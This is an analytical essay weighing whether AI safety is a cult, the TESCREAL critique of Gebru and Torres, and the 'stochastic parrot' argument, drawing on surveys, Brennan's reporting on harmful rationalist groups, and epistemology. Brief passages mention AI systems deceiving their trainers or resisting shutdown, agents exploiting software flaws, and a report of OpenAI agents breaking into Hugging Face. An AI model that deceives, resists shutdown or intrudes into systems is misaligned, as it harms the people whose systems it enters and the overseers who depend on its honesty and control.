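In 2025 the word "cult" began to sound more literal, because reporters had linked the Zizians, a group with roots in the rationalist community, to several killings. That August the rationalist Ozy Brennan described the Zizians and other troubled groups in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* The writer Ian Leslie retold the story in his newsletter, The Ruffian, and likened one group's methods to Scientology's. Andreessen's firm stood by his essay. In January 2026 it reissued a 2023 podcast, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, in which he argues that fears of an existential catastrophe are misplaced.

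Andreessen uses "cult" to mean the movement that warns about AI, while Brennan uses it for perhaps half a dozen small groups within a community that Brennan considers "remarkably functional" as a whole. A reader who saw only the two headlines could easily think that an insider had confirmed Andreessen's charge.

The word "cult" is also vague. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host, Spencer Greenberg, guessed that people associate five to ten traits with cults and start to find a group "cult-y" when it has three or four of them. He thought the rationalists obviously had one of these traits, strong beliefs that most of society doesn't share. Groups that aren't cults can have this trait too, as the first geologists who believed in continental drift did.

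Someone who calls AI safety a cult may mean that its members take their opinions from a leader. This charge would be stronger if members changed their minds whenever the leader did, and weaker if outsiders had reached the same view independently. The critic may instead mean that the group controls or harms its members, which an investigator could check by reading former members' accounts and court records and comparing the group with other communities. Or the critic may mean that the group's beliefs are false, which depends on how AI systems behave and whether the arguments about them are sound.

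### What a follower's agreement is worth

Goldman's extreme case of agreement that adds no evidence is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each copied opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1. Goldman says the same problem arises when people copy a small elite of opinion-makers or when many people repeat one rumor.

Suppose ten people believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and each one's belief, taken alone, is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A novice who starts at even odds should reach very different odds depending on how the ten came to agree.

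| How the ten came to agree | Calculation | Novice's odds on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Each reached the view independently | 2^10 = 1,024 | About 1,000 to 1 |
| Nine copy one leader | 2 × 1^9 = 2 | 2 to 1 |
| Nine partly depend on the leader, and each adds a ratio of 1.2 | 2 × 1.2^9 ≈ 10 | About 10 to 1 |

Even when all nine followers copy the leader, the odds stay at 2 to 1 in favor of the leader's claim. The leader may have good reasons, and the followers' devotion does not weaken them. A critic who proved that AI safety was a guru and his disciples would show that a novice should count one opinion instead of thousands, but would still have to answer that opinion.

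Most real communities fall somewhere between full independence and blind copying. Goldman describes two ways a second believer can be partly independent of the first. The second may reach the belief without relying on the first, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or the second may listen to the first's reasons, look for flaws the first never considered, and agree only after finding answers to them.

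Many people in AI safety did get the idea from Yudkowsky or Bostrom, so for them the question is how critically they adopted it. Some evidence suggests they did more than copy it. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026), a blogger close to the rationalists, links to a 62-page record of a 2013 discussion in which Dario Amodei, Yudkowsky and others debated strategy. He also quotes former OpenAI researchers whose estimates differ. Paul Christiano spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. Blind followers would repeat their leader's estimate, but people who disagree about a number can still have taken the premises behind it from the same few essays, so this evidence suggests partial independence at most.

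Yudkowsky also does not fit the role of guru well. According to Brennan, he has kept his distance from efforts to build the rationalist community, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and seldom tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction. Brennan does find deference, though. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of two of the troubled groups, said of rationalists that "they do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". Brennan adds that many effective altruists defer to more experienced ones, though effective altruists often criticize this themselves. This looks more like deference to Goldman's small elite of opinion-makers than to a single guru, and it is a reason to give less weight to the number of people in the movement.

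Andreessen's remark should be discounted in the same way. He supported the charge by saying that everyone in the Bay Area could see it was true. But investors and founders there talk to each other often, and many may call AI safety a cult because they heard it from one another.

### What other AI researchers think

Worry about AI appears to extend beyond a leader's followers to researchers with no tie to the movement. The best evidence for this comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026, presents the results of the 2024 survey. All the respondents had published at leading AI venues, and Alexander describes them as mostly academics with no company affiliation. He reports that over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently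 strip it of power, and that 72 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

The share may not have risen much since the previous survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023, reports that between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. Most respondents were more optimistic than the label "doomsday cult" suggests. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, though almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

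Skeptics can fairly ask who chose to answer. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that in 2023 the project wrote to about 20,000 authors, everyone it could reach from six leading publication venues, and that 15 percent took part. The later survey used a very similar method. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and the project paid respondents so that people with little interest in the subject would also reply. Grace, who is defending her own survey, concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, but only 10.3 percent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

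The response rate was low, but even if every researcher who didn't take part thought the danger negligible, more than 1,000 of the 20,000 researchers would still have put the chance at 10 percent or higher. That estimate uses the lowest of the 2023 figures, 38 percent of the 15 percent who took part, which is about 6 percent of the total. They would be a small minority of the field, but a large number of people for one leader to have captured.

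Among Grace's respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, and had at most discussed it a few times, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample. This is the best evidence against the charge of guru worship, because people who have barely considered a question are not disciples of anyone who writes about it. For the same reason, it is some of the weakest evidence that AI is dangerous. A researcher who can't remember thinking about superhuman machines may be repeating a newspaper or a film, as in Goldman's example of the rumor.

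*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before it began, their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The wording differed a little and AI had advanced in the meantime, but the main reason for the gap is probably that worried people go to such events. Someone who knew AI safety only from its gatherings could easily conclude that its members all think alike.

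Some researchers have direct evidence of their own. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. One signatory, the computer scientist Dawn Song, wrote that her team's tests had shown AI agents finding and exploiting flaws in real software, so she did not have to take this on a leader's word. However, the signatories had seen the text and often each other's names, so their signatures are not independent, and the statement does not mention extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems, but people can want that for many reasons.

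Hinton and Bengio are probably the strongest counterexamples to the idea that worry about AI spreads from a guru to disciples. Both were eminent long before they took up the cause in 2023, and Hinton left Google to do so. Alexander cites them to rebut a different charge, that AI companies spread the warnings for profit. Their colleague LeCun has a similar background and isn't worried, so their example shows that an independent expert can come to worry about AI, not that most would.

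### Harm inside rationalist groups

There is much better evidence that some groups have harmed their members. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with such groups, and prefers to call the groups "dysfunctional" rather than argue over what counts as a cult. The interviewees included Brennan's former partners and former clients. Those ties gave Brennan unusual access but make the essay less independent than an outside investigation.

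The Zizians are a loose collection of vegan anarchists who hope to transform humanity through technology, and Brennan links them to six violent deaths. Members stabbed their landlord with a sword. Leslie writes that a gun battle in Vermont killed one Zizian and a Border Patrol agent, and that another Zizian's parents were found shot dead at home in Pennsylvania. Brennan attributes the violence to an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Under this version, the Zizians were always to escalate when threatened, presumably because nobody threatens a person who is certain to fight back. Brennan admits that any account of the group is speculative, because it has no former members to interview.

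In one respect, the Zizian case fits the usual picture of a cult poorly. A man accused of murdering a witness against several Zizians seems to have had little contact with the group's central figure, Ziz, beyond reading her blog, so she is unlikely to have controlled him through isolation or sleep deprivation. Brennan's interviewees mostly insisted that in other groups, too, the beliefs themselves had done the damage and isolation had only made it worse. Leslie adds that most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians.

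Staff at Leverage Research, an organization that set out to build a complete theory of psychology, diagrammed each other's minds in sessions that lasted for hours. One trainer who broke people down in these sessions was losing sleep to panic attacks herself. Some researchers came to believe that mental processes could pass from person to person, and called them demons, at first as a metaphor. Leverage gave its staff work, housing, meals and something like therapy, and they often found their friends and partners there too, so some were helpless when they left. But a Leverage team developing a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal, and Brennan thinks groups with practical goals generally do.

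Brennan describes the leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, as an alleged rapist. One former member said that the worst harm came from the leader's teaching that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives, rather than from the sexual misconduct or the pressure to take drugs. The teaching left the member unable to trust people for a long time. Another former member, who had spent years in a dead-end job, still valued the experience of running a construction crew there.

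The leader of Black Lotus also manufactured agreement. When a follower objected to something he had done, he asked several others for their opinion and sent one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. To the objector, this conversation would sound the same as one with a supporter consulted at random, but it would be weaker evidence that the leader was right. Suppose four followers each side with him 80 percent of the time when he is right and 50 percent when he is wrong. Support from one of them chosen at random would be 1.6 times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. But the chance that at least one of the four supports him is 99.8 percent if he is right and 93.8 percent if he is wrong, so a visit from a supporter is only about 1.06 times as likely if he is right.

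Part of Brennan's explanation concerns AI. People who expect AI to end the world soon may find it hard to care about anything else, and many of them lack the skills to work on the problem. Some then join any project that promises to make them useful, or spend months trying to fix their own minds. Very high stakes can also seem to excuse bad conduct. "'Something, something dead babies' justifies an awful lot," one interviewee said.

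The same beliefs helped other people. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he joined Benton House, an early shared home for rationalists. He got out of bed because he thought the future of the universe depended on it, and he learned to program. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities.

Brennan's essay cannot show whether such groups are more common among rationalists than elsewhere. That would require a count of the people involved and a comparison with, say, churches, start-ups or political groups of a similar size. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Six deaths are a lot for a small community, but all are connected with one violent group, which is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

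The community has long discussed this danger. Yudkowsky's "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult" (2007) argues that groups devoted to a cause drift toward cultish behavior unless their members work against it. His "Cultish Countercultishness", from the same year, discusses the anxiety people feel about joining anything that might be a cult. These warnings are to the community's credit, but they didn't prevent what happened at Leverage or Black Lotus. Brennan's more practical advice includes keeping friends outside the group, keeping work, housing and therapy separate, and distrusting any long chain of reasoning that ends in permission to hurt someone.

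### Why a harmful group can still be right

Ancient accounts describe the Pythagoreans as a secretive sect who followed a master and refused to eat beans, but this has no bearing on whether their theorem is true. Harm inside a group is evidence against its claims about AI only if such harm is more likely when the claims are false than when they are true. Brennan's explanations give little reason to think it is. A frightened young person who feels useless and believes AI is about to endanger everyone is just as easy to exploit whether or not the belief is true, because holding the belief is what makes the person vulnerable. The harm is therefore about equally likely either way, and is little evidence against the claims.

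The harm can matter indirectly, because if a community's habits of thought led some members to believe in demons, a novice has reason to rely less on conclusions that come from the same habits. Brennan thinks two of these habits, acting on every implication of an idea and breaking ordinary rules to pursue a goal, are risky but sometimes useful. Rationalists were early to take COVID-19 seriously, and Brennan notes that their clearest successes have concerned events in the outside world, not human nature. A novice could reasonably discount what a Leverage researcher says about minds and, to a smaller extent, what rationalists in general say about AI. That isn't a reason to discount their arguments or to discount what Hinton says.

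Andreessen's comparison with millenarian sects bears more directly on whether the beliefs are true than the rest of his charge does. Every past prediction that the world was about to end has been wrong, so a novice should give little weight to the mere fact that a group is making another. But anyone alive to check would find only failures, because a correct prediction of extinction would leave nobody to record it. The sects also usually relied on scripture or revelation, which outsiders could not test, whereas proponents of AI safety make some claims that outsiders can test, such as that AI systems will sometimes deceive the people who train them or resist being switched off. Skeptics who want to show that the beliefs are false can start with those claims.

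## The acronym TESCREAL

In 2023, two critics of the AI industry, the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", named a movement TESCREAL, after seven schools of thought that they regard as parts of one utopian worldview. They trace that worldview to eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who has children. They put Andreessen in the same movement as the AI safety advocates he calls a cult. According to Torres's Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Andreessen's Twitter profile for a while included "TESCREAList".

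### Seven movements

Gebru and Torres were writing about people who belonged to several of these movements, and their draft became unmanageable because they had to list the affiliations each time. Torres proposed the acronym to save space. Its letters roughly follow the order in which the movements emerged.

| Movement | Central idea | Modern form dates from |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome human limits such as aging | Late 1980s |
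| Extropianism | Intelligence and lifespan can grow without limit, helped by free markets | 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon surpass people and transform civilization | 1991 |
| Cosmism | Humans should merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe | 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason and decide better | 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good | 2011 |
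| Longtermism | Improving the long-term future is a key moral priority | Late 2010s |

Most of the dates come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a public guide to Gebru and Torres's work. "Rationalism" here means the community around the website LessWrong, not the older philosophical doctrine. Extropianism has mostly merged into the later movements. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), treats cosmism as a near-synonym for extropianism and points out that without the C the letters could be rearranged to spell REALEST.

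### The argument

Gebru and Torres made their full case in "The TESCREAL bundle", which the online journal First Monday published in April 2024. They wanted to know why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine that could do almost any intellectual task. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains that they used the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. Their argument has four steps:

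1. The seven movements share founders, members and funders, so it makes sense to treat them as one bundle.
2. The bundle descends from eugenics by way of transhumanism and keeps many of its prejudices.
3. The bundle's vision of utopia drives the race to build AGI.
4. Warnings that AGI could wipe out humanity belong to the same vision, and they help AI companies avoid answering for harm they already do.

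The claims about founders, money and the origins of transhumanism are historical, and anyone can check them against documents. But it is guilt by association to conclude that someone in the bundle must share a famous member's beliefs, or to judge whether a warning is true by who first gave it.

One argument in the paper doesn't depend on its historical claims. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers test a product against its intended use, and that a system meant to do everything has no specific use to test against. They conclude that developers can't properly test AGI for safety and should build systems with a defined purpose instead. Their example is Galactica, which Meta advertised as able to summarize papers, solve math problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. A developer could reply that it can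 test a general system for particular dangers, such as helping people make weapons, without listing every use. A reader who dislikes the acronym could easily miss this ordinary engineering dispute.

### Shared people and different beliefs

Nick Bostrom fits the bundle best. In a public conversation with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres describes him as a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity, works closely with the cosmist Ben Goertzel and helped found longtermism. His Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Yudkowsky fits almost as well. He was an Extropian, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and started LessWrong in 2009.

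These facts are easy to verify, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky are among the best-connected people in the network, so anyone who starts from them will find many connections. Torres's definition adds to the problem by counting anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements as a TESCREAList. A nurse who reads LessWrong and gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities on the advice of effective altruists would qualify. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong complained, "I've never in my life met a cosmist", though critics had apparently treated him as an ally of cosmists.

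Brennan, writing in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, agrees that the concept describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that the future will soon become very strange and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. The comparison supports Torres's claim that doomers and accelerationists share a worldview despite their disagreements.

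Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. Many effective altruists accept the arguments about dangerous AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other galaxies. Torres had partly answered this in 2023 by granting that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views, while insisting that the most influential ones often do. That answer is fair if the subject is who shapes the AI industry, but it doesn't justify applying the word to the nurse.

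James Hughes and Eli Sennesh went further in a 2023 essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", calling the concept a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible philosophies. Some of these philosophies do conflict, since extropians trusted free markets and regarded pessimism as self-fulfilling, while Yudkowsky expects disaster and wants governments to prevent it. Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which combines enthusiasm for new technology with progressive politics, so his career is evidence against treating transhumanism as the creed of right-wing billionaires. He and Sennesh were still discussing the acronym's faults and possible alternatives to "bourgeois futurism" on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025).

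The charge of conspiracy thinking is only partly fair. A conspiracy theory alleges a secret plan, and Gebru and Torres rely mostly on published manifestos and public grants. Putting people in an unflattering category does not accuse them of a plot. But Torres also writes that these ideologies have "infiltrated the highest echelons of power", which makes open fundraising and persuasion sound covert. Brennan notes that every social movement does most of what Torres objects to, such as advising governments and cultivating journalists.

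### The link to eugenics

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for a program to encourage "fit" people to have children and discourage others. California sterilized people whom officials judged unfit from 1909 until 1979. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism" in an essay on how humanity could transcend itself, and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres call Galton's program the first wave of eugenics. The second wave followed the development of genetic engineering, and its enthusiasts hoped to improve people within a single generation rather than by breeding over many.

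Transhumanism's historical link to eugenics is real, but its implications are less clear. Modern advocates of enhancement generally want individuals and parents to choose it, whereas much of what was wrong with California's program was that officials forced it on people. Torres replies that even a "liberal" eugenics would end up restricting freedom in practice. That prediction may be right, but Huxley's presidency of a eugenics society does little to support it.

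The evidence that old prejudices survive is stronger. In the 1990s Bostrom sent the Extropian mailing list an email claiming that Black people are less intelligent than white people. When Torres found it, Bostrom apologized for using a racial slur but, Torres says, did not withdraw the claim. Torres also says that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, known for his writing on race and IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described a system that the movement's leaders tested for scoring people. It deducted points for having an IQ below 120 or working on global poverty, and added points for working on AI safety.

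All of this is a good reason to distrust these people on questions of race, and to ask whose interests they considered when they set their organizations' priorities. But it is no evidence about a stranger who shares their worry about AI. Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* compares the TESCREAL analysis to picking a random atheist and insisting that he is as murderous as Stalin. The comparison is unfair as a description of the documented cases, but it fits judging the nurse by Bostrom's email.

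Gebru qualified the link at the Truthdig event. She said that the people in the last part of the acronym, from rationalism onward, don't have to be transhumanists, although longtermists seemed to her very much like them. She saw a wish to maximize some kind of utility in all the groups. But Jeremy Bentham published a theory of maximizing happiness almost a century before Galton coined the word "eugenics", so that wish did not originate with eugenics. She also remarked that eugenicists "wanted to do the most good possible". She was right if she meant that good intentions excuse nothing. But the remark is guilt by association if it is meant as evidence of a connection, because the campaigners against child labor also wanted to do good.

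### Who pays for AGI

Gebru and Torres have solid evidence that people in the bundle helped start the race for AGI. Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007, with a title suggested by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. DeepMind's founders won backing from the investor Peter Thiel after a Singularity Summit in 2010. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, gave OpenAI $30 million, and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies supplied $500 million of the $704 million that Anthropic raised within a year.

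Some of the links are weaker than they look. Globaia's list of payments includes one of $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the explanation beside it, the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a separate organization whose director advises xAI. Gebru told her audience that Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and announced xAI "the next day". Globaia puts the gap at three months, which is still short enough to support her complaint about his inconsistency.

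Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but holds that the ideology matters just as much. This claim is harder to check than whether a grant was made, because it depends on what the companies would have done without these beliefs. It isn't refuted by ordinary investors joining later, since idealists may have started a race that others now continue for profit. David Sacks says effective altruist money turned Americans against AI, while Gebru and Torres say it helped to build AI. Both could be true, because donors have funded AI companies and warnings about them.

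Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist* mocks a talk by Gebru and sums up one of her points as "People who want to build AGI are basically Nazis." Alongside this caricature, it raises a real objection, that she portrays men who have spent their careers warning about AGI as obsessed with building it. Both descriptions are partly true of Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned that the default outcome of a misaligned AGI is doom, but he also thought people should build an aligned one. The objection is stronger for Yudkowsky, who now campaigns to stop the research. Since the same belief drives one person to build AGI and another to try to ban it, it doesn't fully explain the race to build AGI.

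### Judging a claim by its origin

Gebru calls the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of her institute, DAIR, accuses the movement of using the language of safety to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalized groups. The harms she and Torres describe include the treatment of Kenyan workers, some of whom earned as little as $1.32 an hour labeling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. They also quote the physicist Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who, when asked about present harms such as biometric surveillance, said that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter".

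This is a serious complaint about priorities, and no company should excuse bad pay by pointing to the end of the world. But the workers would deserve better whether or not AGI could kill everyone, so their treatment can't settle whether it could. Rejecting the danger because of where the idea came from is an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a claim is true by its origin. Galton's eugenics doesn't discredit his statistics. He introduced correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in software.

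The origin of a belief does matter when a listener relies on its source. Suppose a novice puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent, then raises it to 20 percent because a famous researcher is worried. The novice later learns that the researcher took the idea from a novel at sixteen and would have believed it whatever the evidence. The researcher's worry is then no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1), so the novice should go back to 5 percent. Going to zero would be the genetic fallacy, because a carelessly formed belief can still be true.

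Gebru and Torres could use origins in this legitimate way if everyone who fears AI had absorbed the fear from the bundle. Hinton and Bengio are hard cases for this argument, as they are for the cult charge, and Gebru says that neither man used to belong to the bundle. Her explanation is that Bengio talked to Tegmark and was suddenly in "full-blown Doomer mode", while Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI. These contacts may explain how the two men met the argument, but people usually hear good arguments from someone too. Torres recalls that the movement struggled for years to persuade scientists like them. People who resist an idea that long are not obviously quick to adopt it through contact, though this doesn't show that they were right to change their minds.

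The bundle also has trouble explaining fear of AI because Torres puts both Yudkowsky, who thinks doom is nearly certain, and Andreessen, who thinks it is very unlikely, inside TESCREAL. If the worldview produces both opinions, then it does little to explain why someone holds one rather than the other. It may better explain how bad they think extinction would be. Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain 10^58 people living in computer simulations. By that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10^48 would save 10^10 lives on average, more than the number of people now alive. Torres fears that such calculations could justify almost any sacrifice of living people.

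Brennan replies that philosophers generally treat such conclusions as paradoxes to escape, and that people who worry about AI mostly think the danger is near and substantial. Chloe, who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent, could reach an expected loss of 160 million lives by counting only people alive today. But Gebru did not invent the argument, since she remembers someone telling her more than ten years ago that even a minuscule chance of catastrophe made AI the most important thing to work on. A novice can find out which argument a proponent is making by asking how likely they think catastrophe is.

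Brennan thinks the real disagreement with longtermists is about facts, chiefly how dangerous AI is. That is mostly right about AI, but Brennan also traces Torres's critique to "a complete rejection of technological progress", citing earlier essays in which Torres called for slowing or halting innovation and ending economic growth. If Torres meant this literally, Brennan is right that many sick and disabled people would die as a result of doing so, but that would not make Torres wrong about who funded DeepMind. Torres says that people can reject longtermism and still care about future generations, and gives climate change and nuclear waste as examples.

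Another reply, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Exploring the anti TESCREAL ideology*, applies the same genealogical method to Gebru and Torres. It traces their rhetoric to Christian debates of the early and middle twentieth century about determinism and the millennium. The history may be accurate, but it doesn't show that Gebru and Torres are wrong, just as tracing Yudkowsky's ideas to Huxley doesn't show that Yudkowsky is wrong.

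### A category and an insult

Scholars use TESCREAL as an analytical category. In *Whose Safety?*, Ahmed et al. (2026) use it to describe the intellectual roots of AI safety and ask whom the field intends to save. Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, they argue that the bundle's idea of humanity leaves out Black and marginalized people, and that anti-Blackness is itself a catastrophe. This is a reasonable challenge to a field that often reserves the word "catastrophe" for extinction, and it does not depend on the acronym. The acronym brings in a less convincing claim, that most of the bundle's proponents share a "fantasy" of creating superintelligence. A list of famous names cannot show what most proponents believe, but a survey of effective altruists or LessWrong readers could test the claim.

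People online often use the word to condemn. It's Her Factory's *Professional Philosophy in the Age of Neoreaction*, a blog post, defines TESCREAL as "neoreaction that leans analytic". Neoreaction is a movement hostile to democracy, and "analytic" refers to the style of philosophy common in English-speaking universities. This definition would include effective altruists who buy malaria nets and have never written against elections. Opponents of the term have mocked it in return. *The Great Idolatry* calls the acronym "trendy" among technology skeptics and offers a parody, "R9PRESENTATIONALism", as a name for an ideology in the arts.

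Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, called TESCREAL "highly polemical" and said it ignores the many strands in the history of AI that don't fit its story. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which does not address the complaint about history. The 2024 paper contains a better answer. It acknowledges that many people working toward AGI do not share these ideologies and claims only that the ideologies drive the race to build it.

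## The phrase "stochastic parrot"

Three years before the TESCREAL paper, Gebru helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot". *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a stochastic parrot produces likely sequences of words without reference to what they mean. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote the paper with Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

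Skeptics have since used the phrase to belittle AI and the people impressed by it, who have in turn used the phrase to belittle the skeptics. The phrase is relevant to the dispute over AI risk because anyone who believes AI is only a parrot will probably conclude that it can't threaten anyone.

### A paper about size

The paper's main question was whether language models had become too big. BERT, a Google model from 2019, had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Switch-C, which Google built two years later, had 1.57 trillion.

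Bender and colleagues began with environmental harm. They cited an estimate that training one translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. That figure is far from typical, because the training included an automated search for the best design. Training BERT once took about as much energy as a flight across America. Bender and colleagues also asked who bears the harm, noting that the Maldives may be under water by 2100 and that nobody was building large models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

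GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on text that included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. Bender and colleagues argued that models absorb prejudices from such text and pass them on, and that developers should collect only as much text as they can document.

The paper's sixth section, where the parrot appears, explains why people mistake a model's output for meaningful speech. People understand each other partly by guessing what the speaker intends, and they do this even when there is no speaker. Extremists could therefore fill a message board with invented supporters, and fluent mistranslations could mislead readers who can't check the original. Israeli police had already arrested a Palestinian man after software mistranslated something he wrote.

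Google, which employed Gebru and Mitchell, objected to the paper. According to the Wikipedia article *Stochastic parrot*, the head of Google AI said it "didn't meet our bar for publication". Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google name the paper's reviewers. Google refused and told her it was accepting her resignation. Employees protested because they thought the company wanted to silence her.

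### The octopus

The parrot rests on an argument that Bender had made a year earlier with another computational linguist, Alexander Koller. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which links those forms to something outside language. They write meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to get across. M pairs each expression e with the intents i it can evoke, and to understand e is to recover i. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, concerns an actual window. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a program that learns from text alone cannot work out M, however much text it has.

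In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it answers "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to send that in reply to similar messages, and A may well be satisfied. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from the few sticks she has, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

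Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear emergency as a prompt, and it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" They also cited more systematic evidence from BERT, which had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. When researchers added examples that negated part of the originals, BERT's score fell to chance, because it had been relying on accidental clues in the wording.

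*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the octopus alongside an older thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. In Searle's version, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The answers are fluent, but the person understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle assumed that the room would answer perfectly, whereas Bender and Koller predicted that a system with access only to form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

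They allowed that a program might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from computer code that comes with unit tests, which list the output the code should give for particular inputs.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who call AI a stochastic parrot may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Language models have no access to meaning | A sound theory of meaning on which they have it, or training that connects words to the world |
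| They will therefore fail at tasks that require understanding | A model that succeeds at such tasks |
| Deploying them does harm | Measurements that find little pollution, bias or deception |

Searle would accept the claim about meaning but reject the prediction of failure. The claim about harm doesn't depend on either of these, since something can do harm without understanding anything, as a coal-fired power station does.

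The slogan makes it easy to confuse different claims. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?*, describes people who were angry at the hype around what they called a mere "stochastic parrot", a glorified autocomplete that makes laughable errors of common sense. Their complaint combines the claim that the model's output has no meaning with the claim that it contains mistakes, so a model that stopped making the mistakes would seem to refute both. Headlines also mix claims. Bender's *Media* page, where she lists her interviews, includes a July 2025 interview with the Swiss broadcaster RTS whose title calls AI a stochastic parrot with no ability to reason. The 2021 definition covered only language models and did not mention reasoning.

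The LessWrong post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* attributes the confusion to the lack of a clear definition, and finds the critique refuted on some readings and still valid on others. The definition in the original paper is fairly clear, but few people who repeat the phrase have read it.

Some people conclude that a language model is harmless because it is "only a parrot", which neither paper supports. Bender and colleagues thought meaningless text was dangerous because people would trust it. The inference also fails as a reply to AI risk proponents, who worry about what a system might do. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, regardless of whether they understood language.

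### From thesis to taunt

Calling a language model a parrot easily becomes an insult to the people who admire it, since anyone impressed by a parrot's conversation is gullible. The phrase caught on, and the American Dialect Society chose it as the AI-related word of 2023.

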